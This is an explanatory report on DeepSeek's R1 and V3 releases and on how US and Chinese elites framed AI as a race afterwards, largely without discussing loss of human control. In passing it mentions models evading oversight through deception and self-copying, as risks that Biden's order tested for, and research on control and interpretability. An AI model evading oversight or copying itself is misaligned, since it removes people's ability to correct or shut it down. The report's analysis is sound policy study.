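# DeepSeek's January 2025 releases and how American and Chinese elites talked about AI risk afterwards

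## What DeepSeek released in January 2025 and how each capital then saw AI risk

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. Its controlling shareholder is Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 the company published R1, a language model that came close to the best American models of the time, and let anyone download it for free. A week later American technology shares fell sharply. Many in the United States called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the country into a national space effort. In China the release became a source of national pride.

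Some researchers fear that people could lose control of very capable AI systems. This danger would be easier to reduce if the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both took it seriously. DeepSeek's releases could have made that harder by turning attention to winning. Judging whether they did requires comparing what elites in the two countries thought before January 2025 with what they said and did afterwards. "Elites" here means senior officials, legislators, heads of AI companies and the experts who advise them.

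### V3 and R1

DeepSeek released two models within a month. It announced the first, V3, on 26 December 2024 (DeepSeek, 2024), though some press accounts date it to 10 January 2025, when the company's free chatbot app came out. V3 is a general-purpose language model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training that determine what the model writes. It uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it costs less to train and run than its size suggests.

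R1 is a reasoning model: a language model trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had introduced the type in September 2024 with a preview of its o1 model. DeepSeek's researchers started from the base version of V3 and describe the rest of the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, which learned by trial and error on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. The program rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping to a set format. Training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, where "better" meant better than the rest of the group:

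$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked solutions at this stage. Over 10,400 training steps, its answers grew longer, it began to recheck its work, and its score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

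R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and training on ordinary tasks such as writing. The research group Epoch AI considers the use of reinforcement learning for reasoning the real improvement of R1 over V3.

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1" and released it under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters ("weights"). DeepSeek called it "fully open-source", which slightly overstates its openness, since the company did not publish the training data. The licence also permits distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek also published six smaller models that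 it had distilled from R1.

Open weights limit a developer's control over its model. DeepSeek cannot change or withdraw copies of R1 that other people have already downloaded. OpenAI could do both with o1, because users reached it only through servers that the company or its partners ran.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of the excitement arose because DeepSeek had apparently trained a leading model for about $5.6 million, when American companies were spending far more. That figure covers only the chip time used to train V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates it by multiplying the hours that DeepSeek's 2,048 chips spent on the model by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek gave no figure for R1's additional training until September 2025, when it published one in the journal *Nature*, CTV News reported.

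| Training stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing example data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

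The V3 researchers stated that their total excludes earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. The day after the market fall, Matt Sheehan and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, explained in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025) that it also excludes the cost of buying the chips, building the data centres and hiring a large technical team. A company that wanted to repeat DeepSeek's work from nothing would need much more than $6 million. Even so, Winter-Levy thought the efficiency was real. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had used more than 16,000 chips and about ten times the money to train its latest system.

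The chips were H800s. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips for training AI, made the H800 as a weaker version of its leading product that it could sell to Chinese customers under American export controls. The United States introduced these limits on advanced chip sales to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later to include the H800. According to Winter-Levy, the controls had little real effect before then, and DeepSeek bought most of its chips while the sales were still legal.

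R1 was therefore a poor test of whether the controls work. Winter-Levy thought it cast doubt on the most hopeful theory behind them, that they could stop China from training any highly capable model, but did not rule out the more modest theory that they slow China down. Liang had named access to computing power as his company's main obstacle. Sheehan added that the shortage probably helped make the company's models efficient, since Chinese engineers had to make do with what they had.

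### The market fall of 27 January

Investors reacted on Monday 27 January. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025), in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, reported for Reuters that Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%, wiping out $593 billion of its market value. This was more than double the previous record for a one-day loss on Wall Street. (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* gives a slightly lower figure.) The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 3.1%. Electricity companies had some of the worst falls. Vistra, which had risen on hopes of selling power to data centres, lost 28.3%.

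Investors sold because, if a company can train a good model on fewer chips, the world may need fewer chips, fewer data centres and less electricity than they had assumed. Sheehan pointed out at the time that cheaper models might instead lead people to use so much more AI that total demand for chips rises.

By that Monday R1 had been public for a week and the cost figure for a month, but many more people were now paying attention. Over the same days DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. On Sunday the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on X that R1 was AI's "Sputnik moment". The comparison spread quickly, though people dispute how well it fits.

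### Loss of control, and two different gaps

Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Discussions of DeepSeek often use the word "control", but most of them concern something else. They may be about the Communist Party's control of information, as when a Chinese regulator requires a chatbot to keep to the official line on Taiwan, or the Chinese state's control of a product, as when an American legislator worries that the DeepSeek app sends users' data to Beijing. Both are serious matters, but people remain firmly in charge of the system in each case, so a politician can discuss the dangers of Chinese AI at length without addressing loss of control.

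The capability gap is how far the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones, in test scores or in months. R1 made it look small, at least compared with o1. The gap in concern is the difference in how seriously American and Chinese elites take loss of control, as shown by their statements, rules and institutions. Either gap can change without the other. A Chinese company could catch up with OpenAI without anyone in either capital changing their mind about the risk, and the gap in concern could close even as both sides came to care less.

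The same four questions apply to every speech, bill, rule and report about DeepSeek from here on:

1. Who spoke?
2. How did they describe the rival country?
3. Did they mention loss of human control over AI?
4. What action followed?

The second question tests for race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win. The fourth is included because people can say things without acting on them. A "no" to the third question is weak evidence when it comes from a single speech, since people leave out many things they care about. It is stronger evidence when it recurs across many speakers or when the speaker is writing law.

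### Washington before the release

The main American policy on AI risk before 2025 was an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Most of this long order deals with matters such as fraud, discrimination, jobs and privacy, but it also mentions loss of control. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a class of powerful models by the serious risks they could pose. Its three examples are help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

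The order required companies developing models that met this definition to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests, including any tests of whether a model could copy itself and spread. The requirement applied at first to models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Training operations are commonly estimated as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For V3 (37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens), that gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold, so the requirement would not have covered V3 even if an American company had built it.

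Biden's order called on the United States to lead in AI while also promising to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". Within days of the signing, the administration announced a US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department to test advanced models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before release.

Two months before R1, Congress's own advisers took a quite different view. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that reports to Congress each year, made 32 recommendations. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted the first as calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental task. *U.S. Government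 Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) reported one commissioner's reasoning that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance in their favour.

An official advisory body described China as the opponent in a race. Its recommendation dealt with money and speed but didn't address how to keep control of a system that outperforms people at everything. Congress had not funded any programme of the kind it recommended when R1 came out. Still, the recommendation shows that describing AI as a race with China was already respectable in Washington before most politicians there had heard of DeepSeek.

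### Beijing before the release

China's record before 2025 is harder to interpret. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. The next month, at a summit in Britain on the most advanced AI, China joined the United States and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which listed unintended problems of control among the risks. Xi and Biden also discussed AI in California that November, and their officials held a first round of talks on it in Geneva in May 2024. The Geneva talks had few public results. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

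The strongest domestic signal came in July 2024 from the Third Plenum, a meeting at which the Communist Party's leadership set economic and political policy for the coming years. Its decision called for "building AI safety oversight systems", in the translation used by Corvino and Li (2024) in *Survey*. The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", so the phrase could refer to oversight of machines that escape human control, leaked data or banned political content. The same decision listed AI among eight technologies the Party considers critical to modernising the country. Corvino and Li noted that China had begun to regulate AI in 2021, well before most countries, but that public money for AI safety research remained scarce. They judged China's position on AI risk the least clear of any major player's.

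Corvino and Li's study is a rare survey of people likely to join the Chinese elite. In April 2024 they surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in the country. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each respondent a small sum.

- 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed.
- 85.3% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI.
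- 60.7% rejected the idea that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.
- 17.3% thought AI could come to threaten the human race, and 63.7% did not.
- 35.2% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, and 43.3% opposed it.

When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI with the wrong goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. When they ranked the risks of AI, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. So the students gave the danger some weight among AI's problems, but few expected it to happen.

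American polls from 2023 seem to show more concern, but they covered the general public and were taken a year before the student survey. Corvino and Li cite a YouGov poll in which 44% of American adults thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction, and a clear majority favoured a pause. In another American poll they cite, adults ranked AI last among similar causes of extinction. The students had to give their WeChat accounts to be paid, which may have made some of them careful, especially about regulation and cooperation with the United States, where the popular answer matched the government's. The survey suggests that young educated Chinese had little concern about loss of control in 2024, but it cannot show that American elites were much more concerned.

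Beijing's willingness to regulate had also depended on how well it thought China was doing. According to Sheehan, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Chinese government believed it had largely caught up with the United States, and this confidence helped it to be hard on its technology companies. ChatGPT shook that confidence, and officials eased their rules on generative AI. Sheehan expected DeepSeek's success to bring the company favour and resources at first, and perhaps tighter state control later. If he was right, a smaller capability gap could lead to more regulation in China, though not necessarily the kind that addresses loss of control.

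### From 20 January to 17 February 2025

The main events of the next four weeks fall into this order:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Donald Trump takes office and revokes Biden's AI order | DeepSeek releases R1; Liang attends a meeting with Premier Li Qiang |
| 21 January | Trump announces Stargate, a private plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure | |
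| 23 January | Trump signs a new order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI | |
| 26 January | Andreessen calls R1 a "Sputnik moment" | |
| 27 January | Nvidia loses $593 billion in value; Trump calls DeepSeek a "wakeup call" | |
| 10–11 February | Vice President JD Vance speaks at the AI Action Summit in Paris | Chinese institutions launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, around the time of the summit |
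| 17 February | | Xi meets the heads of private companies, Liang among them |

The first row matters most because it shows that Washington took its largest single step in dropping its safety rules before DeepSeek caused alarm. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day R1 appeared, a week before the market fell. The revocation is one line in a list of 78 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and the reasons Trump gave there concern diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and regulation in general. He mentioned neither China nor any AI model. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform the previous July.

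When Trump revoked Biden's order, the federal duty to report safety tests, including those for self-copying, ended. Some of the order's contents have since returned in a weaker form. In 2026 Trump signed an order that asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but participation is voluntary. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* presents this as a break with his earlier hands-off approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's.

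## How Washington reacted in the first two weeks

Between 26 January and 7 February 2025, investors, President Trump, his AI adviser and members of both parties in Congress responded publicly to DeepSeek. Nearly all of them spoke of a race with China. None of the main posts, speeches and bills contained a warning that people might lose control of AI. The subject came up once, when a Fox News host raised it with Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, the venture capitalist David Sacks.

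| Date | Who | Danger named | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Marc Andreessen, investor | None, though the comparison with Sputnik implies a lost lead | No |
| 27 January | Chuck Schumer, Senate Democratic leader | Lost lead | No |
| 27 January | Donald Trump | Lost competition, though cheaper AI is "a positive" | No |
| 27–28 January | David Sacks | Lost lead, Chinese military advantage, copied models, data sent to China | Only when the host raised it |
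| 28 January | Schumer again | Lost lead, including a military one; China reaching AGI first | No |
| 29 January | Senator Josh Hawley | Chinese military use, surveillance, human rights abuses | No |
| 6 February | Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood | Stolen data, disinformation, lost race | No |

### The Sputnik comparison

Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in a one-sentence post and proposed no policy. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*, wrote that China seemed to have caught up with the United States and might soon pull ahead. Alexandr Wang, who ran the American company Scale AI, was more specific that weekend. He called DeepSeek a wake-up call that "doesn't change the strategy", which for him was to innovate faster than China and tighten export controls on chips.

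Rampell (2025), a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, developed the comparison five days later in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*. He hoped DeepSeek would spur the American government and companies as Sputnik had. He also came closer than any of the politicians to discussing loss of control, writing that AI models are "black boxes" whose behaviour is hard to explain or predict. But the danger he saw in this was that a hostile government controlling the models could distort the truth, for instance about the massacre in Beijing on 4 June 1989. In his account, the models do what their owners want, and the danger depends on who owns them.

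### Schumer and Trump

Schumer repeated the Sputnik comparison in two Senate speeches. The first, titled *Artificial Intelligence* in the Congressional Record, is six sentences long. In it, he warned that competitors would use every opportunity to overtake America. He also described R1 as announced that day, though it was already a week old.

Schumer went further the next day. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, published by Senate Democrats, he predicted that if America fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind "everywhere", including militarily. He said DeepSeek's success was nothing compared with what would happen if China reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. He discussed AGI only as something the United States had to reach before China, and again didn't mention the risk of losing control of AI. That omission matters more here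 than in his first speech because AGI is the kind of system researchers most fear people could lose control of. He asked for legislation and investment to help the United States win, but named no bill.

Trump spoke on the evening of 27 January at a dinner for House Republicans at his golf resort in Doral, near Miami. AI takes up about half a page of the 20-page official transcript, the Trump administration's *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025). Trump said he had revoked Biden's AI regulations so that companies could concentrate on being the best instead of the most woke. He then discussed DeepSeek without much alarm, saying that if the reports were true, a cheaper way of making AI was "a positive", since American companies could use it too and get the same result for less money. After that, he called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

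In the speech, Trump framed AI as a race and promised to win it and "dominate the future", but he hardly presented China as an enemy. He recalled Chinese leaders telling him that America had the most brilliant scientists. He did not mention losing control of AI, and used the phrase "out-of-control" only once, about regulations.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, shared the stage with Trump that evening but took a much harsher view of China. In remarks that day, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2025), he accused China of stealing American intellectual property and called its attempt to get ahead in AI a serious threat to the economy and security.

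Trump's speech also included a plan for a tariff of up to 100% on foreign chips, which could have slowed American AI companies down. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford University, saw a "clear tension" between the tariff and Trump's wish to build more data centres, because the tariff would make them much more expensive (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*).

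### Sacks's argument against safety rules

Sacks drew the most direct lesson for policy. He posted on X on 27 January that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. The order, in the words that Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* quoted, had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" He said more in a Fox News interview the next day. Together his remarks make this argument:

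1. Biden's order put heavy burdens on American AI companies. Sacks spoke of more than 100 pages of them.
2. China would not put similar burdens on its own companies.
3. The American lead is only three to six months, so slowing down could lose it.
4. If China led in AI, it would gain economic and military benefits that no American should accept.
5. The United States should therefore do without such rules.

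The conclusion depends on whether China adopts the same rules. If it did, they would handicap neither side, but Sacks did not think that possibility worth discussing.

During the interview, the host played a 2023 clip in which Elon Musk said there was at least a slight chance that AI "will kill us all". Sacks responded by talking about competition between countries. According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media group, he said that AI was a very powerful technology that could have military uses, and that America had to do everything it could to win.

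Meyer wrote in Fortune on 28 January that Sacks was wrong about China, which had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Rampell agreed with Sacks that Biden's order had been a mistake, but he too described China as the more heavily regulated country, and he blamed its government for a collapse in the number of new start-ups there. If they were right, DeepSeek built R1 under the heavier set of rules, so R1 is odd evidence that regulation makes a country lose the AI race. But much of China's regulation concerned what chatbots may say, and a company can be heavily regulated in this way without having to report, as Biden's order required, whether its model could escape human oversight.

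The claim that Biden's order had held American companies back is also doubtful, since its reporting duty would not have covered a model like V3. Sacks offered other reasons for China's progress. Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* reported that he saw "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and that he thought American companies had become complacent and wasted time on diversity. The more of China's progress those reasons explain, the weaker the case against Biden's order. A supporter of Sacks could answer that the order was a first step towards stricter rules, but R1's release was not evidence of what stricter rules would have done.

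Sacks also considered only the drawbacks of safety rules. If a company could lose control of its own model, its country has a reason to require tests whatever rival countries do. Meyer and Rampell disputed how strict China was, but neither made this argument or discussed what the rules were for.

In July 2026 Sacks again argued for light regulation, this time after the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

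### Divided senators and the call for tighter chip controls

Senators disagreed about how bad the news was, but not along party lines. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) collected their views that week. Mike Rounds, a Republican, thought the United States was "on the right track" but had to stay ahead of a "very aggressive" China. John Cornyn, also a Republican, passed on a suggestion that China might be lying, but thought the technology, if real, was "good news" because American companies could build on an open model. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee, shared Sacks's view that Biden's AI policies had impeded American leadership. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, doubted that DeepSeek was as powerful as it seemed but still wanted to keep China away from the most advanced American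 models.

Other members of Congress wanted to slow China down. John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, led the House committee on competition with China. On 29 January they wrote to Trump's national security adviser, Mike Waltz, about the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under Biden's export controls. MeriTalk reported that they wanted the chip restricted because DeepSeek relied on it. According to the consultancy FGS Global, they also asked for stricter controls on shipments through third countries. FGS Global noted press reports that the administration was already considering limits on the H20.

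Experts disagreed about whether chip controls worked. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that they had so far cut China's capacity to train AI by only 10% to 15%, and might need another year or two to have their full effect. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, thought they were making Chinese companies more competitive. Both were discussing the capability gap, and neither claimed that the restrictions would make anyone's AI easier to control.

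### Hawley's bill to separate the two countries' AI

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the most drastic proposal on 29 January. He argued in Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) that any money or data flowing into Chinese AI would end up being "used against the United States". The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), had three main parts:

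- **Trade.** From 180 days after the bill became law, nobody could import AI technology from China or export it there.
- **Research.** Americans could not develop AI in China or together with Chinese universities, companies or government bodies, or exchange research information with them. Companies that did so would face fines of up to $100 million, and individuals up to $1 million.
- **Investment.** After a year, Americans could not hold stakes in, or lend to, Chinese AI companies that helped the military or state surveillance or had a part in human rights abuses.

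The bill defined technology so broadly that downloading R1's weights could have counted as an import. Ben Brooks, an AI researcher at Harvard, told TechInformed (2025) that the bill would "kill open-source".

Hawley's bill contains no provision on loss of control. One of its definitions of AI covers systems that work "without significant human oversight", but only to determine which products the law would apply to. The bill also defines "control" as foreign investment rules do, where it refers to who controls a company.

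The research ban had no exception for safety, so it would have covered even work on loss of control. An American who worked with Tsinghua University researchers on keeping AI systems under human direction would have risked the $1 million fine, whether or not Hawley had such work in mind. In January 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as only introduced.

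### Bans on government devices

On 6 February, Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and LaHood, an Illinois Republican, proposed a much narrower measure, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. It would stop federal employees from using DeepSeek, or any other AI application from its parent company High-Flyer, on government devices. It made exceptions for national security and research, so officials could still study the product (Brown, 2025, *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*). They modelled the bill on Biden's 2023 ban of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from federal devices.

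The bill was mainly about data, though LaHood spoke of a technology race that the United States must not lose. In *Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from DeepSeek* (2025), published by his office, Representative Josh Gottheimer cited "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data. Brown reported a more modest finding by the security firm Feroot, which had found code that could send some users' login details to a state-owned Chinese telecommunications company that the United States had barred.

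Texas had already banned DeepSeek from state devices, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government use that week. The bans addressed the danger their supporters described, which came from an app connected to DeepSeek's servers. Someone who runs R1's weights on their own computer does not have to send DeepSeek anything.

Trump did not share the alarm. After Gottheimer and LaHood introduced their bill, he called DeepSeek "a good development", according to Scripps News' *Bipartisan effort to ban DeepSeek on government devices amid national security concerns*. When a reporter asked whether it was a national security threat, he said no.

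## How companies, committees and the White House built policy on DeepSeek

Between late January and July 2025, American companies, congressional committees and the White House turned their first reactions to DeepSeek into detailed policy. Most used R1 to argue for what they already wanted, such as tighter chip controls or fewer state AI laws. They barely mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, even those who had spent years warning about it. The White House came closest in July, when it proposed research on how to understand and control advanced models.

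### Amodei's argument for chip controls

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and has worked on AI's risks since 2016. He had called for stricter export controls a few weeks before DeepSeek's success. At the end of January 2025, he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made the controls even more important.

He began with falling costs. AI companies keep finding cheaper ways to train equally good models, and Amodei guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 7 to 10 months earlier that had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Ordinary progress should by then have made a model as good as Sonnet three or four times cheaper. Amodei also thought V3 was weaker than Sonnet, by an amount worth another factor of two in training cost. That gives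 a rough prediction:

$$\text{expected cost of V3} \approx \frac{\text{cost of Sonnet}}{4 \times 2}$$

If Sonnet cost $40 million, for example, V3 should have cost about $5 million, close to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek published. Amodei concluded that V3 was on the usual trend at best, and that it was notable because a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected savings. His estimate depends on a cost that Anthropic has not disclosed and on his own rating of a competitor's model, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

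Amodei argued that cheaper training would not reduce the demand for chips, because better models are so valuable that companies spend whatever they save on training even better ones. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth around $1 billion. A smuggler might hide a trade of that size, he wrote, but would struggle to hide one of $10 billion or $100 billion. He therefore thought the export controls could still stop China from building the more powerful AI that worried him most, even though they had not prevented R1.

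Amodei then described two possible worlds. In a bipolar world, China would obtain millions of chips, and both countries would have extremely capable AI. China might then put more of its talent and money into military uses and take the lead in everything else too. In a unipolar world, China would not get the chips, and only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Their lead might become lasting, because AI systems can eventually help build better AI systems. He argued that only well-enforced export controls could bring about a unipolar world, and he wanted the government to ban sales of the H20 as well.

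404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described the choice more harshly, as one between living under all-powerful American-owned AI and all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. The thinking behind it predated DeepSeek. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policy discussions in 2021 and 2022 first focused on the misuse of advanced AI by anyone, then gradually narrowed to misuse by China.

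Amodei asked for no safety measures, such as tests, standards or talks with China, and he used the word "existentially" only to stress the importance of export controls. In both futures he described, the governments and companies that build very powerful AI stay in charge of it. Few people in the American debate were better placed to raise loss of control, but he made his case to Washington without mentioning it. He was addressing a narrow question, so the omission is poor evidence of what he believed. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon afterwards, he discussed DeepSeek's willingness to produce information about bioweapons, which is a danger of misuse.

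### OpenAI's requests to the White House

OpenAI used DeepSeek to support a longer list of requests in its submission of 13 March 2025 to the White House, which had invited comments on a national AI plan. The company wrote that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It called DeepSeek state-controlled and compared the risk of building on its models with the risk of using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. "State-controlled" was a strong term for Liang's company, although the Chinese government has many ways to pressure private businesses.

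OpenAI asked the government to build more AI infrastructure, use more AI itself and promote American systems abroad. It also wanted federal protection from state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with federal testing.

OpenAI's request on copyright is the clearest example of how a company could benefit from the idea of a race with China, because it presented a dispute between American businesses as a matter of national security. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for training models on their work without permission. OpenAI's defence relied on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. It told the White House that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost fair use.

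OpenAI wrote that the American industry was approaching AGI, but none of its main requests dealt with keeping AGI under human control. It did suggest remaking the US AI Safety Institute as a single "front door" for AI companies dealing with the government.

### Two House committees in April

On 8 April 2025 a subcommittee of the House science committee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, treated China's progress as a reason to regulate less. He warned that the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures could leave American companies facing a patchwork of conflicting rules, and he wanted Congress to set one light national policy. (Another witness, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, spoke about chips and the capability gap.)

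Thierer's argument resembles the one Sacks had made about Biden's order and has a similar weakness, since state rules cannot explain how DeepSeek caught up. Colorado's broad AI law had not taken effect when R1 came out, and California's governor had vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from advanced models the previous September. But Thierer was mainly worried about future laws, and DeepSeek's success is at least relevant to that worry, because a burdensome rule might matter more when the American lead is smaller.

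In May, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The ban would have covered state rules on loss of control over AI as well as rules on hiring software or faked images. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The House committee on competition with China was more interested in DeepSeek itself. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, its leaders, published a report called *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April. They made four main accusations:

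- DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China.
- It altered its chatbot's answers to suit the Communist Party.
- It had probably copied American models through unlawful distillation.
- It appeared to rely on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that American companies could no longer sell to China.

The evidence for these four accusations was uneven. Anyone could check the censorship by asking the chatbot about Taiwan. For distillation, the committee relied partly on information from OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek. The accusation about chips did not establish a crime, because DeepSeek could have bought many of them before the rules changed. None of the accusations concerned a model escaping human control. The committee described DeepSeek throughout as an instrument under the Communist Party's firm control.

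Its main recommendation was to strengthen export controls and enforce them better. The administration had just done part of this. On 15 April Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, a restriction Amodei and the committee's leaders had asked for in January. The restriction lasted three months, until Nvidia announced in mid-July that the administration had promised to license the sales.

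### Vance, CAISI and the AI Action Plan

Vice President JD Vance had set out the administration's view on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He told governments there that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He advised them to be suspicious when a large, established company asks for safety regulation, since the rules might benefit the company more than the public. He promised that American AI would remain the best in the world and warned against cheap technology from authoritarian governments, an apparent reference to China. He did not discuss loss of control. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

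On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been justified as national security. The institute's staff would still make voluntary testing agreements with companies and check models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told them to assess rival countries' AI, including any hidden back doors, and to resist foreign regulation that burdened American companies.

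He did not list loss of control among the dangers. He made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government, much as OpenAI had proposed in March, though the similarity alone does not prove that OpenAI's submission led to his decision.

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July. Sacks was one of three officials who signed the introduction, which compares the race for global dominance in AI to the space race. The plan contains more than 90 recommended actions, most of them meant to speed up AI development, build data centres and sell American AI abroad. It encourages American open-weight models, partly because open-weight models could become the standard in other countries, which was a concern after R1. The White House also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend federal money on AI, a milder version of an idea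 the Senate had rejected three weeks earlier.

The same plan calls for research that people worried about loss of control had wanted for years. The White House asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to start a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its answers), control, and robustness against attack. It gave the practical reason that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict and makes it risky to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake.

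This work would help both a general who wants a dependable weapon and a researcher who fears an uncontrollable system. So the subject could stay on the government's agenda despite the race framing, as long as someone could present it as useful for winning. But the plan put no duties on companies. They did not have to pass a test before releasing a model, or even report their tests, which Biden's order had required. The plan also could not provide money by itself, because Congress controls spending.

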